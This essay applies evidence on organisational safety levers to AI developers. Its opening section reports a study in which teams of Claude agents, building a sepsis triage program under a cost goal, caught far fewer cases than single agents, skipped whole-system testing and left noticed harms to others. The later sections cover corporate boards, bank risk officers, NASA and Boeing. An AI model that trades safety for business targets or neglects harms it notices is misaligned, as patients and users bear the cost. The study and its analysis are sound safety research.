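An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a file system and a command line. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why and tested a range of remedies. Unlike the factory and hospital studies, the experiment ran the same team many times with neither of two measures, with each alone and with both.

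In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught, and the safety goal was at least 95 percent. The business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching the 27 needed to reach 95 percent would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation, although the most popular articles were mostly false.

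Each team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. In the sepsis task, the three most capable models did much worse as teams than alone. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's.

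The researchers traced much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder wrote one module, and often nobody tested the finished program on real data. Agents that noticed missed cases were less likely than an agent working alone to fix them, and sometimes decided the problem was someone else's responsibility.

Many of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Reviewing each coder's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, or requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager. A group chat helped some models. The most effective single measure in the sepsis task was a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. Another measure was for the project manager to write a safety document,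 before dividing up the work, that set out what the system had to achieve. The table shows how many percentage points these two measures added to a team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Safety lead alone | Safety document alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 26.4 | 15.2 | 31.8 | −9.8 |
| News recommender | 1.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 1.7 |

Combining the lead and the document worked better than either measure alone in both tasks, and it was the only remedy that reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. On these averages, though, the two measures were substitutes in the sepsis task and barely complements in the other. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the interactions statistically, and either could be due to chance. Their results illustrate how a combination can work best even when its parts are not complements.

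Part of the negative interaction comes from the limits of the scale. With Mythos Preview, the lead alone added 79 points and the document alone added 54, but the two together could not add 133 because the score is capped at 100. Leaving that model out shrinks the average interaction to about −5. With Opus 4.6, the document added nothing once a lead was in place. A company that could stop most dangerous releases with one lever would likewise have little room to improve by adding a second.

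The two measures also worked in different ways. How often agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it accounted for about three quarters of the lead's effect but only 6 percent of the document's. The document seems to have made coders more cautious within their own modules. Despite these different mechanisms, the measures were partly substitutes, because cautious coding and repairs by the lead can prevent the same harm.

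The news task loosely fits the idea that authority needs information. Ordinary teams noticed harm in about 7 percent of runs there, compared with 27 percent in the sepsis task. A lead who seldom sees a problem has little to correct, which may be why the lead alone raised the safety score by only 1.5 points. Scores were also higher to begin with, leaving less room for improvement. With one model, Opus 4.1, the lead lowered the score by 5.6 points when used alone but slightly improved it when combined with the document. This pattern would be expected from a lever that is harmful on its own, but it is one result among many and may be noise.

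The researchers also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead outside the normal chain of command was enough to make a team's proposals score higher on ethics than the single agent's, and adding a safety document improved them further.

### What carries over to safety levers at AI developers

The safety lead counted as a single lever, but it combined several things that a company would have to provide separately. The lead had a clear responsibility, authority over everyone's work, and access to every file. Nobody could cut its budget or block its promotion. A safety officer at an AI developer who received only the title would be in a very different position. The lead's success is better evidence for giving one party both the job and the means to do it than for any one lever in the list.

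When eight coders were all responsible for fixing any safety problem, the gap remained. This failure of shared responsibility probably does carry over, since it matches what British investigators found in banks before the financial crisis. An AI developer that declares safety everyone's job may have the same problem if it doesn't name someone who must test the whole system before release.

These settings resemble AI developers much less in their conflicts of interest. Steel managers wanted more uptime and Indian mill owners wanted higher productivity, so they had good reason to keep practices that worked. Doctors may resent a checklist, but they don't profit from infections. The agents in the experiment had to trade safety against a business goal, but none of them had shares in the company or a superior to please. Managers at an AI developer, by contrast, may lose a great deal of money when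 a safety lever works. These studies can show whether practices help each other when people cooperate, but not whether someone with a veto needs protection from dismissal, because no one in them tried to dismiss a veto holder.

Safety outcomes at AI developers are also much harder to count. A steel line produces an uptime figure every month, and a large hospital system performs 100,000 operations in a few months. An AI developer releases a few major models a year, and it may never become clear whether a delayed model would have been dangerous. Interactions between levers are even harder to measure, because an experiment that divides its cases equally among the four combinations of two levers needs four times as many cases to measure the interaction as precisely as the average effect of one lever.

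Developers could still test some of the steps that come before a decision. They could plant known flaws in mock release files and randomly vary whether reviewers see the raw test results or a manager's summary, and whether one named reviewer or the whole group has to sign off. Teams of AI agents make larger experiments practical. Five levers can be combined in 32 ways, so testing each combination 30 times would take 960 runs, fewer than the 1,054 in the analysis of the sepsis task. Such an experiment could show which levers depend on others to work. To learn how well the same levers work when the people they restrain have money and careers at stake, researchers have to study real companies, where the levers were not randomly assigned.

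## Does oversight work without information, rank and resources? Evidence from boards and bank risk officers

Corporate boards already have the authority a safety committee would need. They can reject a chief executive's plans and dismiss the chief executive. But outside directors, who do not work for the company, usually depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about it. In the early 2000s, American rules forced many companies to add outside directors, regardless of how easily those directors could learn about the business. A few years later, the financial crisis hit banks whose risk officers differed widely in standing.

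### Why a chief executive may tell a tough board less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers keep quiet when an informed committee would choose projects they dislike. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, add that managers also have a reason to talk, because boards give them advice. A chief executive who reveals more gets better advice but also lets the board monitor more closely. An independent board monitors harder than a friendly one, so the chief executive has more to lose by informing it.

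An example with invented numbers shows how this can backfire. Suppose the chief executive gains 10 units from the board's advice on a plan and loses 25 if the board overrules it. The board can neither advise on a plan nor overrule it without knowing about it. A friendly board overrules 30 percent of the plans it hears about, so the chief executive's expected loss from sharing a plan is 7.5 units. That is less than the 10 gained from advice, so the chief executive shares it. A tough board would overrule 60 percent, raising the expected loss to 15, so the chief executive stays silent. Toughening the board therefore cuts the share of plans it stops from 30 percent to zero. If the directors had a right to see every plan, the same change would raise that share from 30 to 60 percent.

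Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can be best for a company. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) argues that this depends partly on whether the board can commit itself in its dealings with the chief executive. A board that cannot do so, and that knows far less than the chief executive, should lean toward the chief executive if it leans at all. A board that can commit itself should stay neutral or lean against the chief executive.

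Executives also have less reason to share information with the board when they can get advice elsewhere. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who tells the directors less because AI provides private advice and reduces the need for theirs. In the invented example, if AI reduced the value of the board's advice from 10 units to 5, the chief executive would tell even the friendly board nothing. Ferreira and Li predict that companies will respond by making boards less independent, which makes chief executives harder to remove. Executives at AI developers can use the strongest models before anyone else, so their boards may have particular reason not to rely on what executives choose to share.

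### Rules that forced companies to add outside directors

A company in trouble may appoint outside directors to reassure investors, so comparing companies with many and few outside directors runs into the selection problem that Athey and Stern described. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids part of this problem by studying companies that had to add outsiders. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and stock exchange rules approved the next year required a majority of independent directors on the whole board.

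According to a July 2007 draft of the study, about 36 percent of the companies in the sample did not meet the audit committee requirement in 2000, and by 2005 these companies had increased the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the others. The researchers isolated the part of each company's change that its earlier noncompliance predicted and examined how it related to later performance.

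The researchers also estimated how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company, using three measures based on the stock analysts who forecast its earnings: how many analysts followed the company, how far their average forecast missed the actual result, and how much they disagreed. A company with few analysts, large errors and wide disagreement had a high information cost. The researchers combined the measures into an index from one to three.

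On average, outside directors made no clear difference to performance, but they had large effects in opposite directions at companies where information was easy to get and companies where it was hard to get. The table shows the draft's estimates for a 10-point increase in the share of outside directors.

| Change from 2000 to 2005 | Lowest information cost | Highest information cost |
|---|---|---|
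| Return on assets | 2.9 points higher | 3.9 points lower |
| Market value relative to the book value of assets | 19% higher | 31% lower |
| Total stock return | 88 points higher | 69 points lower |

The effects were small at companies in the middle of the index. The published article confirms that the effect was positive where information was easy to obtain and negative where it was hard to obtain.

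This is close to a direct test of one lever with and without another, because the rules changed board oversight while directors' access to information varied across companies for other reasons. The estimated effect of more outside directors on return on assets is 2.9 percentage points where information is easy to get and −3.9 where it is hard to get, an interaction of 6.8 points. The negative figures suggest that more oversight without information can be worse than less oversight, which is a stronger result than complementarity requires.

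The draft includes a simple model of why a rule might help some companies and hurt others. Let Δ be a company's value when outsiders control the board, minus its value when insiders do. Δ falls as information becomes harder to get. The chief executive gets a private benefit α from an insider board, and so accepts outsiders only if Δ is greater than α. A rule that imposes outsiders helps where Δ is between zero and α, because the chief executive would otherwise resist a change that is good for the company. It hurts where Δ is below zero. If α is 5, chief executives will resist outsiders both at a company where Δ is 3 and at one where it is −4, so their resistance alone doesn't show which company would benefit.

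Companies did seem to take some account of information costs. In 1996, the share of outside directors was 6.9 percentage points higher at companies with low information costs than at those with high ones. By 2005, the gap had shrunk to 2 points, probably because uniform rules had pushed outsiders onto boards where they were least able to inform themselves.

### How far the board evidence can be trusted

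Some of the draft's estimates are too large to take literally. One implies that switching from an insider to an outsider majority raises a company's five-year stock return by 387 percentage points when information costs are low. The direction of the effects is more believable, because the interaction with information cost had the same sign for all three measures of information cost and all three measures of performance, and was statistically significant in eight of the nine combinations.

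The rules did not affect a random set of companies either. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, point out that the affected companies had chosen to keep their boards as they were while other companies' boards were already becoming more independent. Information cost is also a lasting trait of a company, and may go with complicated products or an uncertain market. The draft's main equation has no separate term for it. If companies that were hard to understand did badly in those years regardless of who sat on their boards, the equation's estimate of outside directors' effect could wrongly include some of that poor performance.

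Many of the new directors may also have been less independent than the rules intended. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that companies replaced insiders with outsiders who had social or similar ties. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that some companies reclassified directors, which its author considers partly window dressing. A friendly outsider may hear more from the chief executive, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts, but may also object less.

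Evidence on another outcome, earnings management, offers some support. This is the practice of adjusting a company's accounts to make profits look better. More independent boards appear to have curbed it only where outsiders had plenty of information. Curbing it is closer to a safety lever's job than raising profits is, because the directors had to stop managers from doing something the managers wanted to do.

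None of these studies examined directors who were given a new right to information. Analysts' forecasts measure how much outsiders in general can learn, and a director with access to internal documents might do well even at a company that analysts find hard to understand. The evidence therefore supports giving overseers information, but it cannot show how much they would gain from a formal right to it.

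### Risk officers before the financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer is a closer parallel to a safety team. The officer watches for rare, very large losses across the whole bank, while traders and executives earn bonuses from the activities that could cause them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied whether the officer's standing made a difference at 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007.

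Their index of risk management has six components. Four concern the risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether they are an executive, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent members has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average. A statistical method called principal component analysis sets the weights according to how the six components vary together.

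Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was tail risk, defined as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11 percent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. The researchers also compared each bank with itself over time from 1995 to 2010 and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the index preceded a fall of about 13 percent in tail risk.

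By 2008 every bank in the sample had a risk officer, up from 40 percent in 1994, so having one cannot explain why some banks did better than others that year. Banks were much slower to give the officer senior rank. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of them.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether banks did better when their risk officer sat on the executive board, which gives an officer more than a title. Among 372 American banks, those whose risk officer had a seat in 2006 did no better on the stock market during the crisis than the others, once the researchers adjusted for other differences. For 85 mostly larger banks, the researchers also had data on whom the risk officer reported to and how often any risk committee met.

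| Feature of the bank in 2006 | Stock return from July 2007 to December 2008, compared with otherwise similar banks |
|---|---|
| Risk officer on the executive board | No clear difference |
| Risk officer reports to the board of directors | 24 points higher |
| Risk officer reports to the chief executive | 28 points lower |
| Risk committee that never meets | 31 points lower |
| Each meeting of the risk committee | 5 points higher |

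On these figures, a bank was better off with a risk committee than without one only if the committee met about seven or more times a year. The average committee met about four times, and some recorded no meetings. Such committees are hollow levers, and the negative figure is consistent with false assurance. It is also consistent with banks setting up committees for show as their problems grew.

The result for reporting lines agrees with the Basel Committee's later advice that risk officers should have access to the board. But only seven of the 85 banks had an officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. With groups this small and 16 explanatory variables, one or two unusual banks in either group could change the estimate considerably. All six officers who reported to the chief executive sat on the executive board, so high rank did not make up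 for the reporting line at these banks.

Neither study measured the risk officers' staff or budgets. The number of committee meetings shows how much time directors gave to risk, but not whether the officer had enough analysts to examine the bank's positions. The two studies therefore leave the value of a protected budget largely untested.

### Cautious banks or strong risk officers?

Selection is a problem here too, because a cautious bank may both avoid dangerous loans and give its risk officer a high rank. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs that such differences between banks last. The banks that suffered the worst losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

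Comparing each bank with itself removes any difference in caution that stays constant. To deal with changes in caution, the researchers used an outside influence on a bank's risk management, the average change in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. The link with lower tail risk remained. But banks of similar size may also have entered similar businesses or faced similar pressure from regulators, so this does not establish that stronger risk management lowered tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli think it likely that strong risk officers restrain risk and that changes in a bank's appetite for risk affect both the strength of its risk management and the risk it takes.

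Aebi and colleagues write that no valid outside influence of this kind exists for their data. They measured each bank's arrangements before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused those arrangements. But the banks whose risk officers reported to the board may have been unusually careful in other ways.

It is also unclear whether the components of Ellul and Yerramilli's index depend on each other. When they replaced the index with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the board's oversight, higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with pay, while fewer bad loans and lower tail risk were associated mainly with oversight. Over the longer period, neither measure predicted tail risk in comparisons of each bank with itself over time, although the full index did. This may be because the components work better together, but an index of six components can also predict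 better because it is a less noisy measure of a bank's general attention to risk.

### Several combinations that work

*Substitutes or Complements?* (Misangyi and Acharya, 2014) looked at combinations directly, using fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies. The method scores each company from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to a category, such as companies with independent boards. A company's score for a combination is the lowest of its scores for the parts, so a company with 0.9 for board independence and 0.3 for performance-based pay gets 0.3 for having both.

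Researchers then check how consistently a combination goes with good performance. If xᵢ is company i's score for the combination and yᵢ its score for high performance, consistency is

Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ xᵢ.

Suppose two companies score 0.8 and 0.4 for a combination, and 0.6 and 0.5 for performance. Consistency is (0.6 + 0.4) / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.83. A value near 1 means that companies with the combination nearly always perform well. Several combinations can pass this test.

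Penn State News' *Effective corporate governance employs multiple strategies, study says* (2014) reports that the most effective governance combined monitoring from both inside and outside the company with pay that aligned the chief executive's interests with shareholders'. In a 2012 version of the study, Misangyi and Acharya found that governance mechanisms could be substitutes as well as complements, depending on a company's size and how fast its environment was changing.

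The method does not calculate what one mechanism adds to another. A combination can have high consistency even if one part produces the whole effect, or if the parts help separately. The study is good evidence that the value of an independent board depends on its surroundings, but weaker evidence that any two particular mechanisms complement each other.

Later research on other outcomes has had mixed results. *Corporate governance “bundles” and firm acquisitiveness* examined 1,171 acquisitions by American companies between 1998 and 2015 and found both substitutes and complements among boards, executive pay, the threat of takeover and large investors. *Complementary or Substitutive Effects?* studied corporate social responsibility at American companies from 2004 to 2010 and found mainly substitutes. The substitution hypothesis may explain some of these results, since a board and a large shareholder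 both watch the chief executive.

### Profits and safety

An uninformed board can reduce profits without making a company less safe. Suppose a safety committee knows nothing about the models it reviews and refuses 20 percent of releases at random. It would stop 20 percent of the dangerous releases and 20 percent of the safe ones. The committee would fail by Duchin and colleagues' measures, although the public might be slightly safer until the company abolished it. Their results are therefore better evidence that oversight needs information to be worth its cost than that uninformed oversight increases danger.

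Tail risk at banks is a better stand-in for safety because it concerns rare, severe losses. But it measures losses to the bank's own shareholders, whom directors are supposed to protect, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people with no stake in the developer.

Better-equipped directors may use their abilities to pursue goals other than limiting risk. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed managers to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. They also cite Minton and colleagues, who found that banks with more financial experts among their outside directors took more risk and performed better before the crisis but worse during it. An AI developer's directors could likewise understand a model's dangers and still approve its release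 if they saw their job as protecting the company's lead.

Investors may also be slow to value restraint. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks with stronger risk management had higher stock returns in 2007 and 2008, but not in other years. Aebi and colleagues warn that giving risk officers more power may reduce a bank's performance in normal times. A safety officer at an AI developer might therefore have to keep rank, staff and board access through years when investors see no benefit from them.

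## Do partial reforms last? What happened at NASA and Boeing

Organizations can strengthen safety levers most easily just after a disaster, when few people want to argue for less caution. NASA strengthened its levers after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and again after losing Columbia in 2003. Boeing did so in 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Both organizations then faced schedule and budget pressure again, so their histories show how well incomplete sets of levers held up.

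### NASA's safety office after Challenger

The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended a delay because the cold might stop the O-rings from sealing. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation during a conference call with NASA. No safety staff took part, because nobody had thought to invite them, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

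The Commission found that safety staff had little to contribute. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency but had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At two space centers, safety offices answered to the managers whose work they checked. Nobody had analyzed the trend in O-ring problems, although the type of joint that failed had given trouble on only one of the first nine flights but on more than half of the next sixteen.

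The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA combine several levers in a new safety office. The office's head would report directly to the NASA Administrator, and the office would have direct authority over safety work across the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programs it checked. NASA created the office that July, with its head reporting to the Administrator. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head did not get direct authority over safety work, and safety staff elsewhere in NASA still depended on the programs for money.

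In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organization and called for central funding, which NASA did not provide. The shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by 40 percent during the 1990s, according to Warwick. A 1996 contract transferred much of the remaining safety work to a private company and ended tens of thousands of government inspections. A review in 1999 again found safety staff insufficiently independent. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, which would have amounted to a veto.

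In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the damage, but managers canceled the request. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died. This time safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that they "simply listened and concurred".

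The Board attributed the safety staff's silence partly to how NASA funded safety work. Programs bought safety services from the space centers, so a program's budget determined how much checking it received, and the safety experts' jobs depended on the managers they oversaw. Safety staff also could not carry out detailed analyses of their own, so they could only approve what the engineers and managers had decided or argue against people who nearly always knew more. The head of safety signed the certificate that each shuttle was ready to fly, but without independent analysis the signature added little assurance. An AI developer that made product teams pay for safety reviews from their own budgets would create a similar dependence.

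Between the two accidents, NASA gave its safety staff higher rank and a place in the meetings, but not the money or expertise to challenge anyone. These changes made no visible difference to the decisions about the foam. The Board also thought the reforms had done some harm, because the many changes since Challenger had encouraged people to believe the system was safe. Critics of partial reform warn about this kind of false assurance, though the Board based its conclusion on its judgment of NASA's culture rather than on any measurement.

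Some of the reforms also faded. According to the Board, management actions had gradually undone the changes NASA made after Challenger to its flow of information. The missing safety budget is a different case, because NASA never adopted that reform.

### The technical authority

The Board recommended a technical authority, a group of engineers funded directly by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule. The group would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Waivers mattered because NASA had identified 4,222 hazards that could destroy a shuttle and its crew, and had waived its requirements for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety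 office to have its own resources and direct authority over all shuttle safety staff.

NASA adopted much of this. Universe Today's *NASA Creates an Independent Safety Centre* reports that the agency set up an engineering and safety center that would draw on about 250 people from across NASA. By 2005 the chief engineer had a role in approving launches, and Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reports that this role was independent of the shuttle program in both management and funding.

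At first, individual experts held the technical authority and drew their funding from a common pool. Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in 2005, moved that authority into the regular engineering departments. *The Role of Governance* (Griffin, 2013) describes two chains of command, one for programs and one for the institutions that employ the engineers, which meet only at the top of the agency. If the two sides disagree, either can appeal. NASA applied the system to all its space flight programs, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*.

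| Lever | Challenger, 1986 | Columbia, 2003 | Griffin's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Some safety offices answered to the managers they checked | Head of safety reported to the Administrator but did not control safety staff elsewhere | Engineers' chain of command separate from the program's up to the Administrator |
| Protected budget | No, and staff numbers had fallen | No, the shuttle program supplied most of the money | Yes, separate from program funds |
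| Part in the key discussions | Not invited | Present, but raised no objection | Could appeal to the Administrator |

The system's best-known test came in 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. Program managers decided to launch, but engineering and safety officials appealed because foam might still break off one part of the fuel tank. Griffin let the launch go ahead, and the crew returned safely. He considers this a success for the system because a decision that important deserved top management's attention. He is not a neutral judge, since he had reshaped the system and made the decision himself. Still, unlike in 2003, the objection reached the person who could act on it.

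The technical authority therefore lets engineers force a decision at the top, but it is not a full veto over launches, because an Administrator who cares about the schedule can still overrule them. It has lasted, however. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) recorded decisions to keep its independent funding, clarify people's roles and improve the process for dissent. A policy that NASA (2023) revised twenty years after Columbia still included both technical authority and a formal right to dissent. This fuller set of levers has so far outlived the partial one of 1986, although NASA has not flown the shuttle since 2011 and its managers have faced different pressures since then.

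### Boeing's changes in 2019

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors after the 737 MAX crashes, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the case proceed. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), the court held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for receiving reports about airplane safety and had not responded properly to warning signs, including press coverage of the crashes. If the allegations are true, the directors had full authority over the company but no regular source of information about its greatest danger, unsafe airplanes.

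The ruling did not establish that the account was true, because at that stage the court accepted the shareholders' allegations for the sake of argument (Kramer Levin). The court also inferred that anything in the directors' favor had not happened if Boeing's documents did not mention it (Weil, 2021). The case then settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra), so no trial tested the evidence.

In September 2019, two years before the ruling, Boeing began to fill the gap by creating a permanent board committee on aerospace safety. Its engineers, who had reported to managers within separate business units, would now report through the chief engineer to the chief executive, according to FlightGlobal. A new safety organization would bring together work that had been spread across the company. Boeing (2019) announced that the organization's head would answer jointly to the board committee and the chief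 engineer.

Boeing also changed the reporting lines of employees who approve parts of its work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. These employees had reported to managers in the aircraft programs whose work they approved, but would now report to the safety organization, according to Insurance Journal (2019). By 2022 Boeing also had a chief aerospace safety officer who reported regularly to the board committee. Boeing (2022) describes weekly safety reviews attended by the heads of the company's business units and by FAA staff.

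Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing in 2020, as Koenig (2024) reports. The expert panel first met in March 2023 and published its findings in February 2024. According to the FAA, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. It also found that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

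The panel thought the new reporting lines had made it harder for managers to interfere with the delegates. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*. The managers who set pay and promotions were also typically in charge of investigating safety reports, sometimes within their own chain of command, according to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees told the panel they had missed an expected raise after voicing a concern, and that Boeing said it strictly prohibits retaliation.

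Boeing had therefore changed whom the delegates reported to without removing every threat to their pay and jobs. This partial reform seems to have helped a little, which is evidence against the strong claim that one lever has no effect without the others. The interviews do not show how often retaliation happened, but fear of it could be enough to keep people quiet. According to The Air Current, employees in every kind of role also doubted that the company's safety programs would last.

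### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, seven weeks before the panel published its report, a door plug, which is a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. The Alaska Airlines plane was carrying 177 people, eight of whom had minor injuries, according to CBS News. The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug the previous September and had not documented the job properly, so inspectors never checked whether anyone had put the bolts back, according to ConsumerAffairs' *NTSB finds Boeing failures caused door plug blowout on 737 Max 9*.

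Boeing's inspections are the clearest example in either history of one safety measure depending on another. Boeing had inspectors, but without a record of the work they did not know there was anything to inspect. More inspectors or a stronger right to reject bad work would have made no difference.

In its final report in July 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing had voluntarily adopted a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and reducing risks. In the two years before the blowout, this system was inadequate and did not identify risks in advance, according to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

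The reforms of 2019 mainly concerned engineering and certification, while the door plug failed because of poor work and poor records in a factory, so it would be unfair to conclude that the board's safety committee had failed. The committee could act only on the information it received, and a weak system for finding risks meant that it received less. Even with a right to every safety report, the directors would not have learned about a job that nobody had properly recorded.

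The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reported that by mid-2025 both Boeing and the FAA had improved their training and processes but still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* also recommended another independent review of safety culture at Boeing's commercial airplane division. The number of reports to Boeing's confidential safety channel more than tripled in a year, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). The increase could mean that staff came to trust the channel or that they had more problems to report.

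### Starliner

NASA and Boeing worked together on Boeing's Starliner capsule. In June 2024, it carried two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight that should have lasted no more than two weeks. Several of its thrusters failed on the way. NASA sent the capsule home empty that September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Starliner landed safely but had another propulsion failure during its return, so NASASpaceflight (2026) considers NASA right to have sent it back empty.

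An independent team later found mistakes dating back to the start of the program in contract management, oversight, technical rigor and leaders' decisions. When NASA released the findings in February 2026, its Administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision making and leadership rather than hardware (Michigan Public, 2026). He also said NASA should have declared the flight a serious mishap from the beginning, and blamed the delay on internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on schedule (ClickOrlando, 2026). Boeing responded that it had made substantial technical progress and significant cultural changes since the flight (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*).

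NASA's technical authority was in force throughout the program but did not prevent years of weak oversight. NASA still chose the cautious option when it faced the most dangerous decision. The separate chain of command may have contributed to that choice, but managers who remembered Columbia might have made the same one without it. Boeing's reforms came too late to influence much of the capsule's early development.

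### Would a fuller set have made a difference?

People study these cases because something went wrong, which makes any missing lever look important. Suppose 80 of 100 engineering organizations pay their safety staff from the budgets of the projects those staff check, and this has no effect on accidents. If ten of the organizations have a serious accident, investigators will find the practice at about eight of them and could plausibly name it as a cause each time.

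Avoiding this mistake requires looking at organizations that did not fail. The Columbia investigators examined three that successfully manage high risks, including the US Navy's submarine program. This helps, but they chose the three for their success, and practices the three share may also be common among unsuccessful organizations.

The reviews of 1990 and 1999 criticized the safety staff's lack of independence before the Columbia accident, so an explanation based on NASA's safety budget is less prone to hindsight bias than most explanations of accidents. But not all outside experts were worried. In 1996, NASA's safety advisory panel found that streamlining the shuttle program had not created unacceptable risks.

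Production pressure might have defeated a fuller set as well. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA was rushing to meet a February 2004 deadline for the space station, and the investigators found that it had cut its safety system when it needed to save money. A protected budget is meant to prevent such cuts, but funding from headquarters would have protected safety staff only from the shuttle's managers. The problem of who controls the levers extended above headquarters to the White House and Congress, which controlled the whole agency's budget and were also demanding savings.

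NASA did not always give in to pressure, however. In the years before the Columbia accident, it stopped launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and cracked parts in the shuttle's propulsion system. Everyone could see that those faults might destroy a shuttle. The danger from foam was unclear, and NASA had never tested what a piece of that size would do to the front edge of a wing. Managers resisted delay most successfully when nobody could show that it was necessary. This supports combining authority with independent analysis, because analysis could have turned a vague worry about foam into a specific reason to stop launches.

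At Boeing, a tougher regulator might have mattered more than any internal lever. The FAA had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with its process for removing parts. The expert panel also found that Boeing and the FAA had overruled delegates' findings. Protecting delegates from Boeing's managers achieves little if the regulator does not support them. Better internal levers and tougher regulation could also reinforce each other, because inspectors learn more from employees who can speak freely.

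The partial reforms may also have prevented accidents. NASA flew 87 missions without a major accident between Challenger and Columbia, and its new safety office may have caught faults that would have destroyed a shuttle. Boeing's weekly reviews may also have caught dangerous faults in its airplanes. Accident investigations are poor evidence about such successes because they start from cases where the levers failed.

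Counting safe flights does not answer the question either. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 that followed. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113 per flight, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68 percent. NASA would have needed about 168 safe flights in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent, more than the shuttle ever flew. An AI developer with a similar risk per release and three major releases a year would need about 56 years to reach the same threshold.

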